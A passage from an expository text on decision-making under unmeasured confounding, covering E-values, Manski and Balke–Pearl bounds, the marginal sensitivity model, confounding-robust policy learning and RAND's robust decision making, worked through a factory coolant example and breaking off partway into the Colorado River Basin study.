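Another complaint is that an E-value only restates the risk ratio. For ratios of 2 or more, it is roughly double the ratio, minus 0.5. VanderWeele and colleagues concede that it adds no information, but point out that few people can do the conversion in their heads. They imagine two studies that both find a ratio of 1.18, with intervals of 1.04 to 1.33 and 1.12 to 1.24. They expect most readers to treat the two as similar evidence, but the E-values for the limits closer to 1 are 1.24 and 1.49, and confounders strong enough to reach 1.49 are much rarer.

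E-values can also show that a fairly weak confounder could explain a highly statistically significant association. VanderWeele and Ding compare two findings about breastfeeding. Its association with less childhood leukaemia was highly significant (p < 0.001) but had an E-value of only 1.8. Its association with less ovarian cancer in mothers was statistically weaker (p = 0.006) but had an E-value of 3.4. A large sample can give a modest association a small p-value without making it harder for a confounder to produce.

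### Many weak variables together

Ioannidis, Tan and Blum (2019) warned in *Limitations and misinterpretations of E-values for sensitivity analyses of observational studies* that dozens of unknown confounders could have a large combined effect even if each was modest. In the coolant example, three can be enough to account for a ratio of 2. Suppose three independent hidden conditions each double the failure rate, and each is present in every run on the old setting and half the runs on the new one. Each one alone inflates the ratio by a factor of only 2 / 1.5 = 1.33, but together they inflate it by 1.33³ = 2.37.

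Ding and VanderWeele's result covers this case if both strengths are measured for the three conditions together. Runs with all three fail eight times as often as runs with none, and are eight times as common on the old setting, so both strengths are 8. Comparing each condition separately with the E-value of 3.41 would lead to the wrong conclusion that the finding was safe.

VanderWeele and colleagues reply that researchers who know of several strong unmeasured confounders should look for better data. Sjölander and Greenland disagree, because the confounders' joint strength can be enormous even when the actual bias is small. They used records of 288,253 Swedish cancer patients to study whether a group of painkillers was associated with later psychiatric diagnoses. For a simulation, they assumed the 14 recorded confounders were the only ones, then treated some as unmeasured.

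Without adjusting for any of the 14 variables, the estimated ratio was 1.24 instead of the true 1.15, a bias of about 7%. The E-value was 1.79. The joint strengths of the 14 variables were 9.93 and 261, which would allow a true ratio as low as 0.13. Adjusting for the five most influential variables cut the bias to below 1%, but the lowest possible true ratio was still only 0.70, and it did not rise above 1 until Sjölander and Greenland had adjusted for 11 variables. The strengths are so large because they compare the most extreme combinations of the variables, which hardly any patients have.

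VanderWeele and colleagues had already proposed getting round this by imagining a coarser version of the hidden variable that, when adjusted for, removes nearly all the bias. In their example, a variable with strengths of infinity and 55.6 is grouped into five categories with strengths of 2.17 and 1.55, and adjusting for these categories leaves less than 1% bias. Sjölander and Greenland accept the mathematics but doubt that anyone could guess the strength of an imaginary grouping of a variable they had never measured. They think a high E-value can give false reassurance and a low one can cause false alarm, and they would reserve the method for a single known confounder.

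That restriction would allow its use for wear if the engineers have thought of wear and believe it is the only important missing variable, but would exclude an agent with a two-column log and no idea which other variables matter.

Weak confounding is even more dangerous when decisions are repeated. *Quantifying Robustness to Unmeasured Confounding in Time-Varying Treatment Confounder Settings* (2026) extends the E-value to treatments that continue over time, assuming that the biases from each step multiply. Under that assumption, a bias of only 1.26 at each of three steps is enough to produce a ratio of 2, which corresponds to an E-value of 1.83 per step.

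### How researchers use E-values

Blum, Tan and Ioannidis (2020), in *Use of E-values for addressing confounding in observational studies*, examined all 87 papers they could find up to the end of 2018 that reported E-values for their own data. These papers reported 516 E-values in total. Only 14 papers concluded that confounding probably threatened any of their main findings, and only 19 compared their E-values with the strength of confounders expected in their field.

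The size of the E-value seems to have had little influence on these conclusions. The median E-value was 1.82 where the researchers thought confounding was unlikely to affect the result, 1.88 where they thought it was likely, and 2.02 where they gave no opinion. Discussion was no more careful in papers that did not report E-values. Of 69 comparison papers from the same journals, 52 did not mention unmeasured confounding.

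VanderWeele and Mathur (2020) responded to the review in *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*. They noted that 33 of the 87 papers gave an E-value for the estimate but not for the confidence limit, and that 34 named specific variables that might be missing. The median E-values for the confidence limits were more encouraging, at 1.49 where researchers dismissed confounding and 1.28 where they did not. VanderWeele and Mathur recommend reporting both E-values, naming the likely confounders, and comparing the E-value with the strength of measured variables.

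Some researchers have treated the E-value as a test to pass. *Geotemporospatial and causal inference epidemiological analysis of US survey*, on cannabis and birth defects, cites a view that E-values above 1.25 generally indicate a causal effect. A risk ratio of 1.05 already gives an E-value above 1.25, and VanderWeele and Ding deliberately set no cut-off. *Causal Inference of Blood Pressure Reduction and Coronary Heart Disease Risk* (2026) reports E-values of 1.96 for its estimate and 2.18 for the lower confidence limit, which is impossible because the lower limit is closer to 1 and so must have the smaller E-value. It then compares these E-values with shares of variance for age and body mass, which are on a different scale.

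Other recent work follows the advice more closely. *Interpretable Discovery of Heterogeneous Causal Dose-Response Curves* (2026), which studies an air pollutant and deaths in US counties, gives an E-value of 1.40 for a ratio of 1.089, along with E-values for each subgroup and its confidence limit. *Sensitivity Analysis for Unmeasured Confounding in Medical Product Development and Evaluation* (2026) reviews which methods suit which kinds of unmeasured confounding and shows how to interpret the results for regulators. Its 2023 preprint describes an alternative called the G-value, the distance from no effect to the nearer confidence limit. The factory can compare the G-value directly with its failure rates. For the coolant log it is about 5.7 percentage points, while the actual bias from wear is 15 points.

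### What an agent can do with an E-value

An E-value is only a threshold. To choose an action, an agent also needs the probability that hidden confounding exceeds that threshold, and how bad it would be to err in each direction. The E-value of 3.41 would be the same whether a failure meant a scratched part or an explosion. *The impossible confounder*, a study of COVID-19 vaccines, supposes that a confounder is between 1.1 and 10 times as common among vaccinated people, and calculates how strongly it would then have to be linked to the disease. These results are also thresholds, and to turn them into a probability, the agent would need a prior for the confounder's strength. Choosing a prior would again be difficult, though this one would cover the strength of a confounder instead of every possible causal model.

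Choosing the action with the highest E-value would not make the agent more cautious. The E-value rises with the observed ratio, so if the agent compares several new settings with the old one, the setting that looks best in the log has the highest E-value, and the naive model would choose that setting too.

Worse confounding can raise the E-value. Suppose the operators had never used the new setting on worn machines, and the log still had 400 runs on the new setting and 600 on the old. The failure rates would have been 6.7% and 21.7%, a ratio of 3.25, and the E-value would have risen from 3.41 to 5.95, although the true effect of the new setting would have been just as harmful as before.

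If the agent does use a threshold, it should calculate it for the point at which its decision would change. VanderWeele and Ding allow any target in place of "no effect". For a target ratio T, the formula becomes:

E = (RR + √(RR × (RR − T))) / T

Suppose changing the coolant is expensive, and worthwhile only if the old setting's true failure rate is at least 1.25 times the new one's. The E-value is then (2 + √(2 × 0.75)) / 1.25 = 2.58, so a weaker hidden variable could make the change a mistake. *A sensitivity analysis for non-inferiority studies with non-randomised data* (2025) adapts the method to a similar problem, where a new treatment must not be much worse than the old one.

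The most promising use of an E-value is to prompt an investigation. The agent could ask the engineers whether they know of anything that is at least three or four times as common on the old setting and also multiplies failures by three or four. An engineer who had heard the worn machines could suggest wear. In *Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference* (2026), language models do part of this job by calculating the E-value for a published study, judging whether a confounder that strong is plausible, and suggesting three variables the study may have missed.

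Once someone has named wear as a candidate, the agent can estimate its prevalence and effect and stop using the E-value. If nobody can name a candidate, a low E-value is still a reason to run a trial. VanderWeele and Ding similarly suggest that researchers who expect a small E-value from a planned study may do better to wait until they can afford a randomised trial. To get a range of possible failure rates for each setting instead of an E-value, the agent must first choose a limit on hidden confounding, such as the sensitivity parameter Λ.

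### Missing variables that E-values do not cover

E-values address only confounding. VanderWeele and Ding warn that measurement error, selection bias and missing data can also produce a false finding. *Invited commentary*, by Fox, Adrien and colleagues, argues that epidemiologists' attention to confounding may make these other problems seem less important than they are. If the operators had logged only half the failures on the new setting, its real failure rate in those runs would be 20%, the same as the old setting's, and the apparent benefit would disappear without any confounder.

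E-values also can't reveal harm to an outcome that nobody recorded. *Outcome-wide longitudinal designs for causal inference* (2018) recommends calculating a separate E-value for each outcome in a study, since some effects are more robust than others, but this requires data on each outcome. The factory can calculate an E-value for failures on the machine it is running, but not for corrosion on the machine next door or the operators' exposure to coolant mist, because it has no record of either. Even a very high E-value for failures would not be evidence that the mist is harmless.

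The method can be falsely reassuring about a condition that never varied in the logs. If every logged run took place in winter, winter was equally common on both settings, so RR1 is 1. The bounding factor is then 1 × RR2 / (1 + RR2 − 1) = 1, however strongly the weather affects failures. This is correct for the winter runs, because the weather did not distort the comparison between them, but the new setting could still fail far more often in summer.

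## Bounding what each action could do

Partial identification gives the agent a range of possible failure rates for each setting, whereas an E-value gives only a single threshold. The range includes every rate that fits the log and any assumptions the agent is willing to make about hidden variables. If the highest rate in one setting's range is below the lowest in the other's, the first setting is better whatever the hidden variable turns out to be.

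### Bounds without assumptions

Suppose the factory had put all 1,000 runs on the new setting. According to the log, 400 runs did use it, and 40 of those failed. The other 600 used the old setting, and nobody knows how many of them would have failed on the new one. That number could be anywhere from 0 to 600, so the total would be between 40 and 640 failures, a rate of 4% to 64%. For the old setting, there are 120 known failures and 400 unknown outcomes, so the range is 12% to 52%.

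The economist Charles Manski published bounds of this kind in 1990. Bellot and Dhir (2026), in *Foundation Models for Partial Causal Identification*, give the general form, where x is an action and y an outcome:

P(x and y) ≤ P(y | do(x)) ≤ P(x and y) + P(not x)

These ranges include the true rates of 20% and 15%, but also the naive model's 10% and 20%. The difference between the settings, new minus old, could be anything from 4 − 52 = −48 points to 64 − 12 = +52 points. With two actions, this range is always 100 points wide, however long the log is, because every run leaves exactly one outcome unknown. It always includes zero because each run might have ended the same way on the other setting.

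Although these bounds can't rank the settings, they can show that a model is wrong. For example, an agent's model must be wrong if it predicts that the new setting would fail in 2% of runs, because 2% is outside the bounds. The bounds hold whether the hidden variable is wear, job difficulty or something nobody has thought of, because the calculation doesn't depend on what the variable is.

### Narrowing the range with a causal graph or an instrument

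To use more knowledge than this, the agent needs a way to search through every hidden variable that might exist. Alexander Balke and Judea Pearl showed in the 1990s how to do so when the recorded variables have only a few possible values. Junzhe Zhang, Elias Bareinboim and others later extended the approach to other causal graphs.

As Bellot and Dhir summarise, however complicated the hidden causes are, all that matters about a run is which setting it received and how it would have ended on each setting. There are two settings and four patterns of response (failing on both, on neither, only on the new or only on the old), so every run belongs to one of eight types. Any hidden variable can be represented by the proportions of runs in each type. The log fixes four sums of these proportions, and a computer can search for the proportions that match those sums and make a failure rate as high or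 as low as possible.

A causal graph restricts the search. If the engineers knew that no hidden variable influenced both the setting and failure, each of the four response patterns would have to be as common among runs on one setting as among runs on the other. The ranges would then shrink to single values, the naive estimates of 10% and 20%.

An instrument restricts it less. An instrument is a variable that influences the action, affects the outcome only through the action, and shares no cause with the outcome. Suppose the day supervisor favours the new setting, the night supervisor favours the old one, and the factory assigns machines to shifts by lot. The shift is then an instrument. This division of the log is consistent with the totals and with the true effect of wear:

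| Shift | Setting | Runs | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | New | 340 | 36 |
| Day | Old | 160 | 48 |
| Night | New | 60 | 4 |
| Night | Old | 440 | 72 |

Because the factory drew lots, the two shifts would have the same failure rate if every machine used the new setting. That rate must be inside both shifts' no-assumption ranges. The day shift gives 36/500 = 7.2% to (36 + 160)/500 = 39.2%, and the night shift gives 0.8% to 88.8%, so the rate is between 7.2% and 39.2%. For the old setting, the night shift gives the narrower range, 14.4% to 26.4%. Balke and Pearl's full method can sometimes narrow such ranges further, but here it gives the same figures. The difference between the settings is now between −19.2 and +24.8 points. This range is less than half as wide as before, but it still includes zero.

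*Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a real instrument of this kind. A US study of job training randomly chose which of its 9,223 applicants were eligible, but about 23% did not follow their assignment. More motivated people may have been more likely to take part, so simply comparing participants with non-participants could mislead. Because eligibility was random, it can be used to bound the effect of training.

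### The marginal sensitivity model

Many logs contain no instrument. The agent can instead assume a limit on how strongly hidden variables influenced past choices. The statistician Zhiqiang Tan proposed a widely used version, the marginal sensitivity model, in 2006. It uses odds, meaning the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. In the coolant example it works as follows:

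1. Calculate the odds of the new setting from the log. These are 400 to 600, or 0.67.
2. Calculate the same odds for each value of the hidden variable. They are 360 to 240, or 1.5, for unworn machines, and 40 to 360, or 0.11, for worn ones.
3. Divide the second odds by the first. The ratio is 2.25 for unworn machines and 1/6 for worn ones.
4. Find the smallest Λ for which every ratio is between 1/Λ and Λ. Here Λ is 6.

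If the log recorded the machines' age, the agent would make these comparisons among machines of the same age. An agent with only the log can complete just the first step, so it has to choose Λ on other grounds. A Λ of 1 means there is no hidden confounding, and an unlimited Λ leads back to Manski's bounds. (Some researchers write Γ for the same parameter.)

By Bayes' rule, Λ also limits how unevenly a hidden condition can be spread. No condition can be more than Λ times as common among runs on one setting as among runs on the other. In the most extreme case, the hidden condition is simply "this run would fail on the new setting". That was true of 10% of the runs on the new setting, so it can be true of at most 10% × Λ of the runs on the old one, and at least 10% / Λ. Runs on the old setting make up 60% of the log, which gives these limits:

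- P(failure | do(new)) is between 0.04 + 0.06 / Λ and 0.04 + 0.06 × Λ
- P(failure | do(old)) is between 0.12 + 0.08 / Λ and 0.12 + 0.08 × Λ

The same restriction applies to runs that would not fail, which lowers the upper limits when Λ is large. For the old setting, it takes effect above Λ = 4, where the upper limit becomes 0.12 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.8 / Λ).

| Λ | New setting | Old setting | New setting certainly better? |
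|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 20% | Yes |
| 1.5 | 8% to 13% | 17% to 24% | Yes |
| 2 | 7% to 16% | 16% to 28% | No |
| 3 | 6% to 22% | 15% to 36% | No |
| 6 | 5% to 40% | 13% to 47% | No |
| No limit | 4% to 64% | 12% to 52% | No |

The agent can certify the new setting as better only while Λ is below 2, the observed risk ratio. This threshold matches the Cornfield condition on how much more common the hidden variable must be in one group. It is lower than the E-value of 3.41 because Λ does not limit how strongly the hidden variable affects failures.

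At the true Λ of 6, the ranges overlap almost completely. A Λ of 2.67 would be enough to include both true rates. The ranges at 6 are wider because they allow for a hidden variable that determines failure exactly, even though many worn machines run without failing. The agent could not certify the old setting as better at any value of Λ, because the ranges always include the naive estimates, which favour the new one.

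### Leaving the baseline only when improvement is certain

When the ranges overlap, the agent can choose by comparing policies with a baseline, such as the current standard of care in medicine. *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement* (Kallus and Zhou, 2018) calculates how much worse than the baseline each policy could do, at most, under any confounding that Λ permits. It then chooses the policy with the smallest such worst-case regret. The baseline's regret against itself is zero, so the agent can keep the baseline unless another policy improves on it under all permitted confounding.

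A proof in *Interval Estimation of Individual-Level Causal Effects Under Unobserved Confounding* (2018) shows why by treating the choice as a game. An opponent picks the action's effect from anywhere in its range, and the agent picks the policy. If the range includes zero, the opponent picks zero, so the agent gains nothing by changing and keeps the baseline. If the whole range is on one side of zero, the agent takes the better action. When the data describe several kinds of case, the agent can change its action for some and keep the baseline for the rest.

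Kallus and Zhou prove that the true regret of the chosen policy is, with high probability, at most the calculated worst case plus an error that shrinks with the square root of the number of cases. For this to hold, Λ must be large enough, outcomes must be bounded, every action must have had some minimum chance of being chosen, and the policies considered can't be too complex. The guarantee doesn't require the agent to know the actual effect of any action.

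In the coolant example, suppose the old setting is the baseline. At Λ = 6 the agent keeps it, which is the right choice. But if the new setting had been the baseline, the agent would have kept it at every value of Λ, and 20% of runs would have failed.

A third possible baseline is to let the operators go on choosing. Hidden confounding can't distort its failure rate of 16%, because the operators' habit would not change. Jin and colleagues consider a similar option for cases where the bounds are too wide to justify assigning a treatment. People who choose for themselves can use information that the policymaker lacks.

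Kallus and Zhou tested their method on data from the Women's Health Initiative, whose observational study suggested that hormone replacement therapy reduced coronary heart disease by 40–50%. In the parallel randomised trial, the researchers had to stop the therapy early because heart disease had become dangerously common among the women receiving it, and prescriptions afterwards fell by 80%.

Kallus and Zhou learned policies from the records of 48,458 women in the observational study and evaluated them on the records of 13,594 women in the trial. The outcome combined blood pressure with an artificial bonus for treatment, which represented relief from menopausal symptoms. The bonus was the same for every treated woman, and they repeated the test with bonuses of different sizes. The baseline was to treat nobody.

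With a bonus of 0.93, the policy learned at Λ = 1.05 scored 0.24 points worse than the baseline of treating nobody, while the policy at Λ = 1.20 scored 0.47 points better. From about 1.28 to 1.38 the policies were up to 0.08 points worse than the baseline, and at the largest value, 7.4, the policy matched it. At this bonus, the method therefore helped only within a narrow band of Λ. With a bonus of 1.5, when treatment was good for nearly everyone, the policy at Λ = 1.05 gained 0.37 points, but that gain disappeared at the largest Λ.

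Kallus and Zhou also offer a less cautious version for situations where hidden confounding is likely to affect only a few exceptional people. It limits the total confounding across the data as well as the confounding for each person.

### Sharper bounds and stronger confounding

Kallus and Zhou's bounds are wider than necessary. Their method weights each logged run by the number of runs it represents. An agent that ignores wear gives each run on the new setting a weight of 1 / 0.4 = 2.5. The correct weights are 1.67 for unworn machines, which had a 60% chance of getting the new setting, and 10 for worn machines, which had a 10% chance. With these weights, the 40 logged failures represent 24 × 1.67 + 16 × 10 = 200 failures in 1,000 runs, which is the true rate of 20%.

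At Λ = 6, each weight may be between 1.25 and 10. The correct weights must average 2.5, so that the 400 runs represent exactly 1,000. Kallus and Zhou do not impose this condition and divide by the sum of the weights instead. For the coolant log, this would give the new setting a range of about 1% to 47% instead of 5% to 40%. The lower end is below the 4% lower bound that follows from the log without any assumptions. With these looser bounds, the agent could certify the new setting only while Λ was below 1.5.

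Hess, Frauen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning Under Unobserved Confounding*, derive a formula for the tightest possible bounds and a more precise way of estimating them. They compared methods on simulated data while increasing the true strength of confounding. The methods that allow for confounding received the correct Λ. The scores show regret relative to choosing treatments at random, so a more negative score is better:

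| True Λ | Standard weighting, no allowance for confounding | Kallus and Zhou | Hess and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1.31 | −1.21 | −1.12 |
| 6 | −0.09 | −0.40 | −0.89 |
| 10 | −0.06 | −0.16 | −0.64 |
| 16 | −0.03 | −0.08 | −0.30 |

At Λ = 2 the standard method did best, so allowing for confounding made results slightly worse. By Λ = 6 the standard method had lost nearly all its advantage over random choice, while the method with sharper bounds kept most of its own. At Λ = 16 even that method had lost about three quarters of its original advantage.

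In another test, Hess and colleagues fixed the true Λ at 7 and gave the methods assumed values from 1 to 100. Their method beat a standard one at every value, while Kallus and Zhou's method quickly returned to its baseline as the assumed Λ increased. Hess and colleagues also used data from the International Stroke Trial, which compared aspirin, heparin, both and neither. They introduced confounding by deleting 60% of the patients in certain groups, defined by treatment and blood pressure, and then removing blood pressure from the data. Their method did best at an assumed Λ of 24, and worse only when the assumed Λ was very small.

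Part of the difference comes from the decision rule. Hess and colleagues' main method chooses the policy with the best worst-case outcome, without comparing it to a baseline. They describe this rule as equivalent to one that uses a baseline, but Jin and colleagues show that the two can differ under hidden confounding. They differ in the coolant example at Λ = 6. The new setting's worst case is 40%, which is better than the old setting's 47%, so Hess and colleagues' rule would choose the new setting, but an agent with the old setting as its baseline would keep the old one.

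Jin and colleagues compared these rules in a simulation with a true Λ of about 4.5. A method that ignored confounding treated 95% of people. The other methods treated fewer people as the assumed Λ rose, and Kallus and Zhou's method reduced treatment most abruptly. The baseline rule with sharp bounds produced the best average outcomes when the assumed Λ was about 2.7, below the true value. Once the assumed Λ exceeded the true one, the baseline rule became too cautious, and comparing worst cases gave better results.

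In the job training study, allowing for confounding changed a recommendation to train nearly everyone into one that favoured people with more education and lower previous earnings. In data on Head Start, a US preschool programme, by contrast, a method that ignored confounding recommended enrolling no children, while Jin and colleagues' method gave priority to children from poorer families whose mothers had less education. Comparing worst cases can favour enrolment because hidden confounding also makes the worst case for not enrolling a child worse.

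### Treatment rules with certified risk

A policy can improve the average result while giving many people a treatment that doesn't help them. Ek and Zachariah (2025), in *Learning Treatment Allocations with Risk Control Under Partial Identifiability*, limit the share of treated patients who fail to recover and look for the policy with the highest overall recovery rate within that limit. They use half the data to construct candidate policies from the upper bounds that Λ allows, and the other half to select a policy that stays within the limit with at least 90% probability.

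In the simulation, patients were aged 30 to 80, and a hidden factor made the treatment ten times as likely to fail in some patients as in others of the same age. The true Λ was 2. When the method assumed a Λ of 1, the policies exceeded the risk limit too often. When it assumed a Λ of 2, the policies stayed within the limit, but more patients overall failed to recover because the method withheld treatment from some who would have benefited.

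To apply this rule, the factory would need only the upper limit for the new setting. If it can tolerate failures in 25% of runs, it can adopt the new setting if Λ is at most 3.5, since 0.04 + 0.06 × 3.5 = 0.25. With a tolerance of 15%, Λ must be at most about 1.8. These figures leave out sampling error, which Ek and Zachariah's method would add. The rule would allow the factory to adopt a setting that is worse than the old one, provided the new setting's upper limit is within the tolerance.

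### Decisions made in sequence

Bounds widen quickly when an agent makes a series of decisions. Suppose each machine goes through ten runs, and on each run the operators independently have a 40% chance of choosing the new setting. Only 0.4¹⁰, or about 1 in 10,000, of the logged sequences would use the new setting every time, so without assumptions the log would put almost no limits on the possible outcomes of always using it. The bounds can stay wide even with a modest Λ. At Λ = 2, hidden confounding can increase the weight on a single run from 2.5 to 4, a factor of 1.6. If it can do this at every step, the weight on a ten-run sequence can be wrong by a factor of 1.6¹⁰, or about 110.

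Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, call such bounds "exponentially conservative". They avoid this conservatism by assuming that past actions do not influence the hidden confounder, which could be, for example, a fixed characteristic of each patient or something that varies at random from step to step. Under this assumption, they derive the tightest bounds on a policy's long-run average result. Calculating these bounds exactly is practical only for small problems, so they also provide an approximate method.

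Wear doesn't fit this assumption well. If the choice of coolant affects how fast a machine wears out, today's choice influences the hidden variable tomorrow. An agent that applied the bounds anyway could trust them too much.

*Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (Taufiq, 2024) derives bounds that hold for sequences of actions under any confounding. It uses them to test digital twins, which are computer models of a particular real system, such as a patient's body. A twin whose predictions fall outside the bounds must be wrong. An agent could test its own causal model the same way, although a model that passes may still be wrong.

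### Continuous actions and learned bounds

If the coolant setting were a dial instead of a choice between two positions, most positions would appear in the log rarely or never. Zhang (2026), in *Sharp Bounds on Continuous Treatment Effects under Unobserved Confounding*, gives an example with a continuous action where the data cannot show which setting is best. The outcome is Y = −X² + U² in one model and Y = X² + U²/2 in another. In both, the hidden variable U determines the action through X = −U/2. Substituting U = −2X gives Y = 3X² in either case, so the two models produce identical data. But if someone sets X to a value x regardless of U, the average outcome is 1 − x² in the first model and x² + 1/2 in the second. Setting X to zero therefore gives the highest average outcome in the first model and the lowest in the second.

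Zhang obtains useful bounds by assuming that small changes in the dial have limited effects. One constant limits how fast the expected outcome can change as the dial turns. A second limits how fast the chance of choosing a position can change, for any value of the hidden variable. The agent has to choose both constants, as it does Λ.

Researchers have traditionally had to derive bounds separately for each combination of graph, action and data. Bellot and Dhir instead train one neural network to produce bounds for many problems. They repeatedly draw a random causal model, generate data from it and calculate the true effect of an action. The network learns from these examples to turn a dataset into a probability distribution over possible effects. The random models come from a prior that includes every causal model with discrete variables, so with enough data the distribution should cover the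 whole range of effects that fit the data. Its shape within that range still depends on the prior, so an agent that doesn't want to rely on a prior should use only the ends of the range.

They tested the network on systems with two variables, each with two values, for which the correct bounds are known. With 400 samples, the network's ranges always contained the true answer and had an average width of 0.63, the same as an existing sampling method's. The network took 25 milliseconds and the sampling method about 1.5 seconds. With only 10 samples, the network's ranges were narrower than the sampling method's (0.70 against 0.92) and contained the true answer 99% of the time. A system this small doesn't need a network, since Manski's formula gives the bounds for each action immediately. The tests do not show whether the network works on larger graphs, where it would be more useful.

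### What the bounds require

The agent needs a value for Λ. Researchers often choose one by comparison with the variables they have measured, but the factory's two-column log has no variables to use for this comparison. The agent also needs a list of actions and a record of every outcome it cares about. For unrecorded damage, such as corrosion of the machine next door, the range is 0% to 100% on either setting.

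Outcomes must also have a known worst value. If a run can only succeed or fail, the worst value is failure, but the maximum loss is harder to set. Suppose an ordinary failure counts as a loss of 1 unit and a wrecked machine as a loss of 200. Without other assumptions, the average loss per run on the new setting could be as high as 0.04 + 0.6 × 200 = 120.04 units. Doubling the assumed maximum loss would nearly double this bound.

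Choosing a finite Λ would reduce this figure, but it assumes that every kind of run had some chance of receiving the new setting, so anything the new setting can cause would appear in a long enough log. If no logged run on the new setting wrecked a machine, bounds calculated from the log's frequencies put the chance of a wreck at zero, however large Λ is. But if the new setting wrecked a machine in 1 of every 1,000 such runs, there would still be a 67% chance of seeing no wrecks in 400 runs. At Λ = 6, the rate across all machines could then be as high as 4 in 1,000.

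Like E-values, bounds on confounding apply only to the conditions in the log. Ek and Zachariah use a second parameter, similar to Λ, to limit how far the people in a trial may differ from the patients who will receive the treatment. This works if every kind of patient had some chance of joining the trial. If the log was recorded only in winter, no finite value of this parameter would cover summer runs.

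## Testing plans against many models: robust decision making

Two engineers who disagree about Λ will get different bounds from the same log, and they cannot use the log to determine who is right. Around 2000, Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes developed robust decision making (RDM) for such disputes at RAND, an American policy research organisation. In RDM, analysts take a plan and look for the models under which it would fail, rather than arguing about which model is right.

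*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes robust decision making (RDM) as running the analysis "backward". Analysts start from a proposed plan and ask what someone would have to believe to reject it. Planners usually predict the future and then choose the best action for that prediction, which can make them overconfident or leave them arguing about the forecast instead of deciding. These risks are greatest under deep uncertainty, when the parties do not know, or do not agree on, the right model or probabilities. In RDM, analysts use a model only to work out what follows from a set of assumptions, so even a model that nobody trusts as a forecast can be useful.

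### The cycle of analysis

Stakeholders first list their possible plans, the factors they are unsure about and the results they care about. Analysts then run a computer model hundreds or thousands of times, giving the uncertain factors different values each time. Each combination of values represents one possible future.

Next, the analysts calculate each plan's regret in each future, compared with the best plan available there. For the coolant example, three of the models from earlier sections give these figures:

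| Model | Failures, new setting | Failures, old setting | Regret of new (points) | Regret of old (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 10% | 20% | 0 | 10 |
| Wear | 20% | 15% | 5 | 0 |
| Job difficulty | 5% | 25% | 0 | 20 |

A robust plan has small regret over a wide range of futures. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) note in *Tough enough?* that RDM's developers give no rule for how small the regret must be, and presumably leave that to the decision-makers. If the factory accepts a regret of up to 5 points, the new setting passes under all three models and the old one passes only under the wear model. The new setting therefore looks more robust on this short list of models, even though it is the wrong one.

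Thousands of futures produce too many results to read line by line, so analysts use scenario discovery to find simple descriptions of the futures in which a plan fails. A common algorithm, PRIM, starts with a box containing every future and repeatedly removes a thin slice from one side, choosing the slice whose removal leaves the highest proportion of failures. Lempert (2021), in *Decision Support for Wicked Problems*, gives three measures of a good box. Density is the share of futures inside the box in which the plan fails. Coverage is the share of all failures that the box contains. The third measure is the number of factors that define the box, which must be small enough for people to understand it.

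An agency in southern California used the method to revise its water plan, which it had written in 2005 without considering climate change. Lempert and colleagues at RAND describe how analysts tested the plan in 200 futures. In about 120 of them, its total cost was at least 20% above the original best estimate. Three of the six uncertain factors explained these failures, but only when they occurred together: at least 10% less rain and snow, a drop of at least 3% in the amount soaking into the aquifers, and a larger-than-expected effect of climate change on imported water.

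The analysts then redesigned the plan. If the agency checked the gap between supply and demand every five years and acted when it grew too large, the number of failures fell to about 30. The agency chose a version with extra recycling and storage, which reduced failures to 25. Other additions would have removed nearly all the remaining failures, but they were harder to carry out.

Making a plan more robust usually means giving up some performance in particular futures. *On considering robustness in the search phase of Robust Decision Making* (Bartholomew and Kwakkel, 2020) compared three ways of finding candidate plans for a town that releases pollution into a lake. Too much pollution would change the lake permanently. One method searched for the best plans in a single reference future, another searched for the best plans in each of several futures, and a third searched for plans that were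 robust over a whole set of futures. The more a method considered robustness during the search, the more robust its plans were, but the worse they did in individual reference futures. Plans that adapted to the state of the lake were more robust than fixed ones, but adapting did not reduce this trade-off.

### Scenario discovery in the coolant example

Suppose the factory's engineers suspect that wear matters but have not measured it. They can vary three factors:

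- a, the share of worn machines among runs on the old setting
- b, the share of worn machines among runs on the new setting
- k, how many times as often worn machines fail, on either setting

Let a and b each take the values 10%, 20% and so on up to 90%, and let k be any whole number from 1 to 6. That gives 9 × 9 × 6 = 486 futures, all of which fit the log. The plan is to put every machine on the new setting, and it fails if the old setting would have caused fewer breakdowns. By the formula for Fisher's gene, this happens when wear inflates the observed ratio by more than 2:

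(1 + (k − 1) × a) / (1 + (k − 1) × b) > 2, or (k − 1) × (a − 2b) > 1

The plan fails in 26 of the 486 futures. These are two of the boxes that a search could return:

| Box | Futures inside | Failures inside | Density | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every future | 486 | 26 | 5% | 100% |
| a at least 60%, b at most 20%, k at least 4 | 24 | 20 | 83% | 77% |
| a at least 50%, b at most 10%, k at least 4 | 15 | 14 | 93% | 54% |

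The new setting is dangerous if the operators kept most of the worn machines off it and worn machines fail at least four times as often. The true values of 60%, 10% and 6 are inside both of the smaller boxes. The engineers can use the search to learn what to look for, but it cannot show that the factory is in this situation. They could find that out by asking the operators.

Suppose nobody has thought of wear. The engineers vary the two failure rates within their confidence intervals, about 7% to 13% for the new setting and 17% to 23% for the old, and also vary the price of the new coolant. The new setting has fewer failures in every future, so a search for futures in which it has more would find none. If the engineers judge the plan by total cost, the search would find the futures in which the extra coolant for one run costs more than roughly a tenth of the cost of a failure. The factory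 might then negotiate a better price and go ahead with the harmful plan.

### The Colorado River Basin study

The Colorado River supplies water to nearly 40 million people in seven American states, and to Mexico. A 1922 agreement divides 15 million acre-feet a year equally between an Upper and a Lower Basin, and a 1944 treaty gives Mexico another 1.5 million. (An acre-foot is enough water to cover an acre one foot deep.) In 2010 the states and the federal agency that runs the main dams began a study of whether the river could meet demand until 2060. After a trial by RAND, the agency adopted RDM for its analysis.

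The Bureau of Reclamation's *Colorado River Basin Water Supply and Demand Study* (2012) did not choose between rival accounts of the river's future flow. The analysts used all four, and combined them with six scenarios for demand and two sets of rules for running the main reservoirs after 2026:

| Source of future river flows | Flow sequences | Futures (× 6 × 2) | Share of all futures |
|---|---|---|---|
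| Measurements from about the past 100 years | 103 | 1,236 | 5.3% |
| Reconstructions of nearly 1,250 years | 1,244 | 14,928 | 63.5% |
| A blend of the two | 500 | 6,000 | 25.5% |
| Climate model projections | 112 | 1,344 | 5.7% |
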